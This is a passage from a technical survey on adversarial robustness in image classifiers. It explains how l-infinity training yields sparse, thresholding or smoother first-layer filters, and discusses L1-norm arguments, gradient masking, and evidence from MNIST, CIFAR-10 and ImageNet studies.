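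The checkerboard is 4 by 4 so that its positive and negative weights balance and the patch's average brightness cancels. (A 3 by 3 checkerboard has five weights of one sign and four of the other.)

The concentrated and smooth filters have the same ratio, and the edge filter's ratio is well above 1, so the l-infinity bound doesn't single out any one of these three kinds. An attacker can erase the checkerboard filter's response, even though the filter matches its texture perfectly, because the texture is faint. If the texture alternated by 0.3 instead of 0.02, the ratio would be nearly 10. Fine-texture filters do badly in practice because fine detail in photographs is usually faint.

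Using more pixels would not make the checkerboard filter more robust. Its response divided by its L1 norm is a weighted average of the pixel values, with some signs flipped, so a larger filter increases the signal and the effect of the attack in the same proportion. Random noise has less effect than an attack because its contributions partly cancel. If every pixel moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the filter's output would typically shift by 0.125, well below its response of 0.32. A standard network can therefore reasonably use faint texture, since only a deliberate attack makes it unreliable.

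The averaging argument also gives a reason for a filter's weight to concentrate on one pixel. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so no filter has a better ratio on a given patch than one with a single weight on the brightest pixel. An averaging filter matches that ratio on a uniform patch but has a lower one on a handwritten digit, because much of the window is blank. With ε at 0.3, the usual value for MNIST, a single weight on an ink pixel of brightness 1 has a ratio of 3.3, while an average over a window that is 40% ink has a ratio of 1.3. In photographs, the brightness of one pixel is little help in identifying the object, and differences between pixels are more useful, so edge filters still have a role despite their lower ratio.

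### Adversarial logistic regression

The ratio describes a filter after training. It is easier to see how training would produce such a filter in a model simple enough that the worst attack can be calculated exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels and predicts one of two classes from its sign. They trained their model to distinguish 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% under an l-infinity attack with ε = 0.25.

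Let the label y be +1 or −1. Ordinary training minimises the average of ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is large when the model is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. The worst l-infinity attack lowers y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\;\zeta\bigl(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\bigr)$$

A term containing the L1 norm replaces the attack, which no longer has to be computed. This resembles L1 regularisation, which keeps weights small by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, where λ is a chosen constant. But in adversarial training the L1 norm is inside ζ, which is nearly flat once the model's predictions are confident enough. The penalty then starts to disappear, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty does not.

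The derivatives with respect to one weight make the difference concrete:

$$\text{adversarial: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[s\,(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - y x_i)\bigr] \qquad \text{ordinary L1: } \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[s\,y x_i\bigr]$$

Here s is the slope of ζ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is small for images the model classifies confidently. If the margin y(w·x + b) is still 5 after the attack, s is about 0.007, so the adversarial penalty for that image is almost zero, while the ordinary penalty is still λ.

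However, s multiplies the benefit of a weight as well as its penalty, so both shrink together, and even a tiny penalty can still determine which weights grow. A weight at zero stays there unless the average of yxᵢ, with images weighted by s, exceeds ε in absolute value. Loosely, the pixel must help the classifier more than an attacker can hurt it by changing that pixel.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that the effect persists for data that a linear model can separate even under attack. On such data, adversarial training by gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest margin on the attacked data. Standard training generally converges to a different direction. One of their examples has two training points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, and an ε of 0.25. The direction with the largest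 standard margin gives the second input half as much weight as the first. But an attacker can reduce the second input of the first point to zero, and the direction with the largest robust margin gives that input no weight. Convergence is very slow, with the error in the direction after t steps shrinking like ln ln t / ln t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

The penalty doesn't fade when the perturbation is larger than the margin of the data. No linear model can then classify every attacked example correctly, and *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) proves that the loss has a single minimum at finite weights. Some examples always remain uncertain or wrong, so the L1 term keeps acting on the weights.

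If the L1 norm is what matters, one could penalise the first layer's weights directly instead of training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST with their maxout network. Adversarial training had worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that, was too strong, and the network got stuck with an error of more than 5% on the training data. With smaller coefficients the network trained, but the penalty had no regularisation benefit.

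This result shows that a constant L1 penalty is a poor replacement for adversarial training. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because Goodfellow and colleagues did not report how the penalised networks performed under attack. It also does not rule out a role for the L1 norm in adversarial training, where the penalty varies from image to image.

### Results for other linear models

Linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, gives the clearest link between the type of attack and the pattern of weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the adversarial loss for one example is

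$$\bigl(|y - x\cdot w| + \varepsilon\,\|w\|_*\bigr)^2$$

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm. An l-infinity attack again gives the L1 norm, and an l2 attack the Euclidean length. The two resemble established methods. The lasso penalises the L1 norm and sets many weights to exactly zero, while ridge regression penalises the squared length and shrinks all the weights without usually removing any.

The difference comes from how hard each penalty pulls on small weights. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard however small a weight becomes, so it can reduce the weight to exactly zero, while the pull of a squared penalty shrinks in proportion to the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables for each. The l-infinity solutions were sparse and almost indistinguishable from the lasso's over a range of ε. The l2 solutions resembled those of ridge regression,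 except that a large enough ε made every weight exactly zero.

Even in standard training, the choice of optimiser affects which attacks a linear model resists best. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) starts from a known result about linear classifiers that separate the training data with a fixed margin. The most robust of these has the weights with the smallest dual norm, which is the L2 norm for l2 attacks and the L1 norm for l-infinity attacks. Gradient descent, the basis of ordinary training, tends towards the smallest L2 norm and therefore the greatest l2 robustness. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends towards the smallest L1 norm and therefore the greatest l-infinity robustness. An L1 penalty with a very small coefficient also gives the greatest l-infinity robustness, without any attacks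 in training.

Even when gradient descent converges to a robust solution, it may do so slowly. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) finds that gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, whereas adversarial training needs only polynomially many. A standard and a robust model trained for the same number of steps may therefore differ partly because one has come closer to a large margin.

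Convolution also changes which weights gradient descent favours. Faghri and colleagues considered a network with one convolutional layer and one output layer, no ReLUs, and filters as large as the input. Such a network is equivalent to a single weighted sum, but gradient descent on its two layers favours weights that combine few spatial frequencies. The resulting classifier is maximally robust to perturbations whose strength is limited at each frequency, but not to perturbations limited at each pixel.

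Sparsity in frequency conflicts with sparsity in the weights. A pure stripe pattern contains only one frequency but has non-zero weights across almost the whole image, while a single non-zero weight contains every frequency equally. For this kind of network, standard training tends towards wave-like patterns, and l-infinity training has to overcome that tendency to produce single-weight filters. The result can't apply directly to 3 by 3 filters, which are too small to isolate a frequency.

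### Filters trained against different attacks

Under l-infinity attacks, the filter with the best ratio on a patch has a single weight, on the brightest pixel. Under l2 attacks, the best filter is a copy of the patch, and under l1 attacks it has equally large weights on all the inked pixels. If the dual-norm argument carries over to a real network, single-weight filters should appear after l-infinity training but not after l2 or l1 training.

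*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini et al., 2019) trained one architecture on MNIST handwritten digits against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks separately. The first layer had 32 filters of 5 by 5 weights. In the l-infinity network, many filters had one non-zero weight and 24 weights near zero. The l2 and l1 networks had no such filters. All three networks were trained without weight decay, so it can't have produced the near-zero weights.

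The networks' robustness was just as specific to the attack. The l-infinity network kept 90.3% accuracy under l-infinity attacks with ε = 0.3 but only 13.6% under l2 attacks with ε = 2. The l2 network kept 69.2% under the l2 attacks and 0.4% under the l-infinity ones.

Single-weight filters also recur across training runs. Mądry and colleagues trained two robust MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and both ended up using three filters, each with one non-zero weight. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes the same pattern in l-infinity training.

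But Tramèr and Boneh also found a result that the dual-norm argument doesn't predict. Their l-infinity network scored higher against l2 PGD than a network trained on that attack, 78.1% compared with 74.7%. The single-weight filters, combined with their biases, hide the gradients that PGD uses, and other l2 attacks broke the l-infinity network easily. Learning the same filters would have lowered the l2 network's training loss, but it didn't learn them. The filters a network learns therefore depend on the path that training takes as well as on the attack's dual norm.

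Croce and colleagues came closer to testing the ratio itself. They added a penalty to ordinary training for every ReLU unit whose input crosses zero too close to a training image. In the first layer, the distance from the image to that crossing is the absolute value of the filter's response plus bias, divided by the filter's L1 norm. The penalty therefore acts on individual filters more directly than adversarial training does. They applied it to small networks with 4 by 4 filters, on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

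Both this penalty and l-infinity adversarial training made the filters sparser than standard training did. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the penalty alone gave sparser filters than adversarial training alone. This supports the idea that limiting the L1 norm relative to the response is enough to produce concentrated filters. The evidence is modest, though, because it consists of pictures, with only five first-layer filters per network for the two colour datasets. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak, and even the standard one misclassified 24.6% of unaltered images.

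### Where the argument stops being exact

Adversarial training limits how much an attack can change the network's final answer, but not how much it can change the output of any particular filter. As long as no ReLU switches between off (an output of zero) and on, the whole network computes weighted sums of the pixels. Croce and colleagues write the weights of those sums as products of the weights in successive layers, leaving out the units that are off. The dual norm of these combined weights determines the largest change to the answer, and it can be very different from the dual norms of the individual filters.

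Suppose one 3 by 3 filter has nine weights of 1, and another is identical except for a zero in the centre. An attack with bound ε can change their outputs by up to 9ε and 8ε respectively. If both filters are active and the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, only the central pixel remains, and the attack can change the result by at most ε. Two filters that look fragile when their weights are plotted would therefore be as robust together as a filter with a single weight of 1.

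The size of a filter's weights is also partly arbitrary, even without batch normalisation, because doubling the next layer's weights on a filter's output offsets halving the filter's own weights and bias. Some evidence suggests that later layers do compensate for the first. In the robust MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, the second layer's weights had a much wider range than in the standard network. Sridhar and colleagues found that the largest weights in the first two layers of their robust ResNet-18 were on average much larger than those in later layers, so the training had not limited all layers equally.

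Adding up the worst case for every filter also overstates what an attacker can do. The perturbation that most increases the output of a left-to-right edge filter also most decreases the output of its mirror image, so no single perturbation can raise both. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this as a reason why L1 penalties are too pessimistic for models with several outputs, and even more so for deep networks.

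The bound of ε applies to pixels, and the changes that reach deeper layers may not be as small or as evenly spread, so the L1 penalty may not extend to the filters there. This is consistent with the lower sparsity that Gavrikov and Keuper found across whole robust networks, since an L1 penalty on every filter should have raised sparsity.

Faghri and colleagues also found that the penalty's strength affects linear and deep models differently. In their linear models, the smallest penalties gave the most robust classifier. For deep networks, they tested TRADES on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable penalty on changes in the network's predictions, and robustness fell as they reduced that penalty.

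If two images differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, an attacker with an l-infinity bound of ε can turn either one into the image halfway between them, and no network of any depth can then tell them apart. For ε = 8/255, 2ε is about 0.063. The faint checkerboard texture differs from a plain patch by 0.02 per pixel, so an attacker can flatten it across a whole photograph, and no combination of filters can recover it.

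## How a first layer cancels perturbations by thresholding

The L1 norm of a filter's weights limits how much an attack can change its weighted sum. The bias and the ReLU can then remove that change completely. If no attack can raise the sum above the threshold set by the bias, the filter outputs zero with or without an attack. A filter that works this way is a thresholding filter. The clearest examples come from a network for handwritten digits, and it is less certain how much thresholding explains about networks for photographs.

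### Inside the robust MNIST network

The robust MNIST network is small enough that a person can look through most of its weights. It has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, a layer of 1,024 units and an output layer. Mądry and colleagues compared a standard version with the two robust versions described earlier, both trained on l-infinity attacks with ε = 0.3.

Each robust network uses only three first-layer filters. Each filter has a single non-zero weight, so it multiplies every pixel by a constant. After the bias and ReLU, the first layer outputs three copies of the digit, each thresholded at a different brightness.

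Adversarial training changed the later layers too. In the second layer, only the weights that act on those three copies matter. The output layer's weights looked much the same in all three networks, but its biases, the constants added to each digit's score, differed. In both robust networks they were far from uniform and followed a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack, so training makes the network less likely to predict them.

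### Which pixels an attack can't affect

A single-weight filter computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

where x is the brightness of the pixel, α is the weight, and β is the bias with its sign reversed. Take α and β to be positive. The output is zero up to a brightness of β/α and then rises with slope α. An attacker can raise the pixel to x + ε at most, so the output stays at zero if α(x + ε) ≤ β, which means

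$$x \le \frac{\beta}{\alpha} - \varepsilon$$

Lowering the pixel also leaves the output at zero, so no attack within the bound can change it. The threshold doesn't protect pixels above β/α + ε, whose output can still change by αε. For pixels between these two ranges, the attacker can switch the unit on or off.

With ε = 0.3, α = 1 and β = 0.35, every pixel of brightness 0.05 or less is out of reach:

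| Pixel | Brightness | Range under attack | Output | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint grey | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.45 |
| Full ink | 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

The ink pixel still varies, though only downwards because brightness can't exceed 1. The benefit comes from the background, which makes up most of a digit image. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) found that about 82% of MNIST pixels are close to 0 and 8% close to 1. An attacker could otherwise add up small changes to all 784 pixels, but the threshold leaves only about 140 that still respond.

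A second threshold can deal with the ink. Consider the difference between two such units:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7)$$

Any brightness from 0 to 0.3 gives 0, and any brightness from 0.7 to 1 gives 0.4, so no allowed attack can change the output for a pixel that starts fully black or fully white. The second layer could subtract channels in this way, which may be why the robust networks keep more than one copy of the image. Mądry and colleagues don't report whether it does.

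Thresholding also appears when training uses no PGD. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) trained an MNIST network by minimising a guaranteed upper limit on its worst-case loss, with ε = 0.1. The first-layer filters were highly sparse, and some were entirely zero. The paper attributes this to an L1 term in the formula for the limit. On average, more than half of the first layer's outputs were provably zero under every allowed perturbation, and relatively few could switch between zero and nonzero. This is stronger evidence than a picture of weights because it covers all allowed perturbations, not just those an attack found.

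### Digits and photographs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied mathematically why binary images are a special case. In one of their models, every pixel is −1 or +1 and has a slightly better than even chance of matching the pattern of its class. A linear classifier can learn this task accurately from one example but needs far more to become robust. Thresholding each pixel at zero undoes every l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, so with thresholding, one example is enough for robustness too. In their other model, pixel values follow a bell curve around the class pattern, and every learning method needs more data to become robust. The amount needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels.

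Photographs have no clear gap between dark and light pixels. If brightness were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 could push about 6% of the pixels across any one threshold. A single hard threshold also reduces a photograph to two tones. Ten thresholds would keep more of the shading but put about 60% of the pixels within reach of a threshold. A ReLU preserves both the shading and the perturbation on the bright side of its threshold. Thresholding can still help with photographs where the network doesn't need the differences in brightness within a dark or bright region.

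### The evidence from CIFAR-10

Gavrikov and Keuper proposed that robust CIFAR-10 networks do threshold their input. Their survey of 71 robust models had turned up many first-layer filters that only sum the three colour channels at one position. For a filter of this kind with colour weights w, the condition for immunity becomes

$$\sum_c w_c x_c + \varepsilon \sum_c |w_c| \le \beta$$

The second term is the L1 penalty again, so smaller weights make the safe region larger. Filters with positive weights block perturbations to dark pixels, and those with negative weights and a positive bias block perturbations to bright ones. A set of these filters could therefore protect different parts of one image.

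To check, they randomly selected some of these filters from a robust WideResNet-34-10 and plotted the difference between each filter's outputs for an image of a cat and an attacked version of it. The difference vanished over whole regions, but the perturbation came through elsewhere. The regions where it vanished varied from filter to filter and included the cat, the background and the foreground.

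These maps match what thresholding predicts, but Gavrikov and Keuper present the explanation as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is visual. They show no maps for a standard network, whose ReLUs also output zero over parts of any image. They also did not intervene on the thresholding, for instance by shifting the biases so that the same regions rise above the threshold and then measuring robust accuracy. Without such a test, the maps show that some channels lose part of the perturbation, but not that this loss makes the network robust.

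Filters can also become concentrated for reasons unrelated to attacks. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 images with 90% of the pixel values randomly deleted. All its first-layer filters had their large weights at the centre. At that rate, two given neighbouring values both survive only 1% of the time, so an edge filter can seldom compare neighbours, and the first layer does better to pass on scaled copies of the remaining values. When the share of deleted values varied at random between 0 and 100%, the network learned a mixture of concentrated and ordinary filters.

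Hosseini and colleagues note the resemblance to the robust MNIST filters and suggest that both kinds of training favour robust features. Their networks resisted PGD better than standard ones under l-infinity, l2 and l0 bounds (the last limits how many pixels may change). But the networks also deleted pixels at test time, in a pattern unknown to the attacker, and the attack averaged its gradients over only ten such patterns, so the filters may have contributed little to that result. The experiment shows that concentrated filters arise whenever neighbouring pixels are unreliable, so finding them in a network is weak evidence that it thresholds its input or resists attacks.

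### Thresholding without adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues tried to make MNIST networks robust without adversarial training by building in the changes they had found in their robust network, including thresholding. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. The paper doesn't describe how they built these networks, so the failure can't be traced to one component, but it does show that reproducing the visible features of a robust network is not enough to make a network robust.

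Schmidt and colleagues later had more success by replacing the first layer with two fixed channels, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), and training the rest of the network on unaltered digits. With ε = 0.1, this alone gave nearly the best robustness then known against attacks of that size. It probably worked better than the hand-built copy largely because the attack was weaker. At 0.1, an attack can change ink pixels only a third as much as at 0.3, and fewer grey pixels are close enough to a threshold to be pushed across it, so the attack makes less difference to the input of the later layers, which had no adversarial training.

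They also combined the fixed layer with adversarial training, and the network then needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. An ordinary first layer could have learned the same two channels, so the fixed layer gave the network no new abilities. It saved the data that training would have needed to find them. On CIFAR-10, thresholding filters made no significant difference, as the theory for binary data would suggest. (Researchers have tried many other fixed or altered first layers, with aims besides thresholding.)

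Input binarisation is the extreme case of thresholding: it rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the network sees the image. An attack can then flip only pixels within ε of 0.5. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that 6% of the pixels in an average MNIST image lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so an attack with ε = 0.3 can alter at most 6% of the rounded image. A standard network with rounded inputs had an error of at most 11.4% under an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, compared with 10.7% for the robust network of Mądry and colleagues under their strongest PGD attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reasonably asks why adversarial training takes so much effort to learn such a simple operation.

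Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, used a broader set of attacks to compare Mądry and colleagues' published adversarially trained network with a standard network and with one that used binarised inputs in training and testing. At ε = 0.3, the bound for which Mądry and colleagues' network was trained, it kept 88% accuracy, while the network with binarised inputs kept 64% and the standard network fell to 0%. Schott and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained network does not do much better than binarisation, and the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, 0.34 for both, supports this. But the 24-point gap at ε = 0.3 is substantial, so thresholding looks like a large part of the adversarially trained network's robustness but not all of it.

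The equal medians also fit the threshold account. Once ε exceeds the cut-off, an attacker can switch on every background pixel at once, so robustness should collapse rather than decline gradually. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply shortly above 0.3. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether attackers can exploit such a cut-off in networks built from lookup tables instead of weights.

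### Robustness tied to one norm

A threshold stops small changes to many pixels but not a large change to one pixel, which l2 and l0 attacks permit. Schott and colleagues tested l-infinity, l2 and l0 attacks. The table gives accuracy within each bound, followed by the median size of the smallest successful perturbation.

| Attack | Standard network | Binarised input | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
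| None | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| l-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 0% (0.08) | 64% (0.34) | 88% (0.34) |
| l2, ε = 1.5 | 8% (1.1) | 3% (0.9) | 35% (1.4) |
| l0, 12 pixels | 19% (9 pixels) | 38% (11 pixels) | 0% (4 pixels) |

Adversarial training made the network four times as hard to fool under l-infinity attacks by the median measure, only slightly harder to fool under l2 attacks, and easier to fool under l0 attacks. Thresholding explains why the training gives no protection against l0 attacks, but not why the trained network does worse than a standard one. It may do worse because its unusually large second-layer weights amplify whatever gets past the threshold.

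Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give a more general reason to expect a conflict between l-infinity and l1 robustness. Their model has one strong feature, worth +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and a great many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists every l-infinity attack below 1, but an l1 attacker can reverse that feature by concentrating the whole perturbation on it. Adding up the weak features instead gives good resistance to l1 attacks but fails under a tiny l-infinity shift to all of them. They prove that no classifier in this model can have a lower average error across the two attacks than a constant guess. A first layer of single-weight filters resembles the classifier that uses only the strong feature, although real digits need not force such a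 complete choice between the two kinds of robustness.

Other changes also get past the threshold. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* rotated the digits by 20 degrees, and both the binarised network and Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified fewer than 5% of them. When an l-infinity attack followed the rotation, accuracy fell to 65% for both. Flipping five random pixels as well lowered both networks' accuracy to below 50%.

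Thresholding can also remove changes that should matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy MNIST model that binarises its input by thresholding and so resists changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. The paper shows edited images that people read as a different digit but that are identical to the original once binarised. The model gives these images the original label with high confidence, and the usual definition of robust accuracy counts that as correct.

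### How a flat ReLU can hide the gradient

Below its threshold, ReLU(αx − β) has zero derivative, so the input gradient that PGD follows is also zero for a background pixel that passes through such filters. In the worked example, the zero gradient is accurate for an l-infinity attacker with ε = 0.3, because no allowed change to the pixel has any effect.

For an l2 attacker, the zero gradient is misleading. A budget of 1.5 is enough to turn two background pixels fully white, since that change has Euclidean length √2, or about 1.41. Both pixels would then cross the threshold and could change the network's answer. But because the gradient at the starting image is zero for both, PGD changes ink pixels instead and may never change the background pixels. The attack then fails, and the network appears more robust than it is. Researchers call this gradient masking.

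The thresholding affected the original evaluation. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with PGD and reported that it kept quite good accuracy under l2 attacks as large as 4.5, a size they said could confuse people. When Schott and colleagues attacked the same network within an l2 bound of 1.5, their version of PGD left 88% accuracy, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final decisions, left 37%. Estimating the gradient numerically instead of by backpropagation also left 88%, because small trial steps on a flat region produce no measurable change.

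Including l2 and l1 attacks in training does not necessarily fix the problem, because a network can lower its training loss by making the attacks' gradients useless instead of by resisting the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on gradient-based l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks. It seemed to resist them all, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%.

A practical check is to compare gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones. Gradient-based attacks have more information, so they should normally succeed at least as often. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports both types for networks trained on l-infinity or l2 attacks. Its gradient-free attacks are the Boundary Attack for l2 and the Pointwise Attack for l1. The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the network errs, then removes as many as it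 can while the network still errs.

| Network and test | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity-trained, l2 test | 68.8% | 18.2% |
| MNIST, l-infinity-trained, l1 test | 61.8% | 5.3% |
| MNIST, l2-trained, l2 test | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained, l2 test | 59.0% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained, l1 test | 16.5% | 49.6% |

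The order is reversed only for the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, the one with single-weight filters. This fits the idea that thresholding hides the gradients. However, the same paper found no consistent relation between the number of such filters and gradient masking, and a network with more of them sometimes withstood gradient-free attacks better. The CIFAR-10 network shows no sign of gradient masking. If its first layer thresholds photographs, it leaves enough of the gradient for PGD to work.

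## Why robust filters respond less to fine detail

Thresholding works best when nearly all pixels are black or white, so it explains little about networks for photographs. Another explanation is that standard networks use faint, fine texture to recognise objects. An attacker can easily overwrite that texture, so adversarial training should favour filters that let less of it through. On CIFAR-10, robust networks as a whole do rely less on fine detail, but there is less evidence about their first-layer filters. On ImageNet, even standard networks depend mainly on low and middle spatial frequencies.

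### What a filter's spectrum determines

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. A filter multiplies the strength of each wave by a fixed factor and never turns one frequency into another. This is the convolution theorem. For one colour, before the bias and ReLU,

$$|\hat a(f)| = |\hat w(f)|\,|\hat x(f)|$$

where x̂, ŵ and â are the spectra of the image, the filter and the output. (With three colours, the network adds the outputs of the three slices, which can partly cancel.) The same factor applies to a perturbation, so a filter that passes fine texture also passes an attack made of fine texture.

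Four example filters show how much the factor can vary. Each has three weights in a row whose absolute values add up to 1, and the columns give the factor for stripes of different widths.

| Filter | Flat patch | Stripes repeating every 8 pixels | Every 4 pixels | Every 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blur (1, 2, 1)/4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Edge (−1, 0, 1)/2 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
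| Laplace (−1, 2, −1)/4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 |

All four filters have the same L1 norm, so an l-infinity attack can change each output by the same amount, ε. If the image has little fine detail, the Laplace filter responds to it weakly and the blur responds strongly, so the attack can more easily overwhelm the Laplace filter's response.

This reasoning applies directly only to the first layer, as *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* acknowledges, because deeper filters don't act on the image itself. The ReLU creates new frequencies. It turns stripes of strength 1 into the sum of a uniform brightness of 0.32, the original stripes at strength 0.5, stripes half as wide at strength 0.21, and weaker, finer stripes. Many networks also discard every second output to shrink the grid, which makes stripes that repeat every two pixels look like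 a flat patch, an effect called aliasing. A deeper filter that passes only low frequencies may therefore still respond to fine texture in the photograph.

Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, found that robust networks produce less aliasing than standard ones when they downsample. So robust networks seem to treat fine detail differently beyond the first layer too.

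### Faint texture against a full-strength attack

Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by averaging the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images. The l-infinity bound does not favor low frequencies. An attacker can raise every pixel by ε, which puts the whole perturbation at frequency zero, or raise and lower alternate pixels by ε in a checkerboard, which puts it all at the highest frequency. Both perturbations have the same Euclidean length, but the checkerboard is much larger relative to the image's content at that frequency.

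Fine detail helps predict an image's label, so a network that ignores it loses useful information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies removed. Accuracy exceeded 50%, even though people could barely see what remained. When they instead removed the high frequencies, leaving only blobs of colour, accuracy exceeded 30%.

Fine detail is less useful than coarse structure to a network that must also handle ordinary images. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports training a ResNet-18 on filtered CIFAR-10 images and testing it on unfiltered ones. Accuracy was 61.7% after training on only the lowest frequencies and 20.0% after training on only the remaining higher ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

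Low frequencies are therefore harder to do without, so robust networks should reduce their use of fine detail first.

### Smoother filters and a noise test

The most direct evidence about l-infinity training comes from the same paper, which has pictures of smoother 3 by 3 filters in a CIFAR-10 ResNet after PGD training with ε of 8/255. Smooth filters respond little to high frequencies, but without measured spectra the pictures are only suggestive.

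The paper also tests the networks' behaviour by tracking their accuracy on filtered images during training. The robust network was largely insensitive to the finest detail but more sensitive than the standard network to a broader band that includes middle frequencies. Adversarial training therefore did not simply make it depend on the lowest frequencies.

Chen and colleagues tested whether first-layer filters block noise. They compared a standard AlexNet with a robust, adversarially trained one, whose 11 by 11 first-layer filters they had found to be smoother. They added mild Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.08, to 17,693 ImageNet images that both networks classified correctly, and measured how the total variation of each first-layer channel changed. Most channels became noisier in the standard network, while total variation barely changed in the robust one. The robust network's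 channels were also steadier in the third and fifth layers, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the lower layers remove most of the noise.

Chen and colleagues trained the robust AlexNet against l2 attacks, so the test doesn't show that l-infinity training has the same effect. The test also doesn't fully separate the effect of smoother filters from that of smaller weights, because smaller weights alone would reduce the total variation that noise adds. Comparing the proportional increase in total variation would avoid this problem.

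Random noise is also much easier to block than an attack, because an attack's changes don't cancel out. If an 11 by 11 colour filter averages all 363 values under it, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 typically shifts its output by only about 0.004. An l-infinity attack at 4/255, or about 0.016, changes each value by a fifth as much as the noise, but it can shift the output by 0.016 by changing every value in the same direction.

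A smoother first layer also did not guarantee better results on corrupted images. Across 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, the robust AlexNet averaged 44.9% accuracy and the standard one 35.1%. But the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 did better than their robust versions, by about 20 and 8 points respectively, even though those robust versions also had smoother first layers.

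### One filter that amplifies noise

The Laplace-like filter in the four-filter network that lost its resistance to PGD shows most clearly that a single filter can matter. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* also explains how that filter undermined training.

The one-step attack used in training assumes that the input gradient is nearly constant throughout the allowed region. Gradient alignment measures whether this is so:

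$$\mathbb{E}\,\cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\bigr)$$

Here η is random noise within the l-infinity bound, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On most patches of a photograph, the Laplace-like filter's weighted sum plus bias was slightly negative, so the ReLU's output was zero. Adding noise of at most 10/255 per pixel pushed nearly half of these sums above zero. The input gradient flows only through ReLUs with positive inputs, so the noisy image had an almost entirely different gradient.

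In a network with one filter whose outputs all have equally large weights in the next layer, the alignment is the number of outputs that are on for both images, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers on for each. If 4 of 1,000 outputs are on for the clean image, and 500, including those 4, are on for the noisy one, the alignment is 4/√(4 × 500), or about 0.09. The clean image's gradient, which a one-step attack relies on, then gives almost no information about how the network behaves a short distance away.

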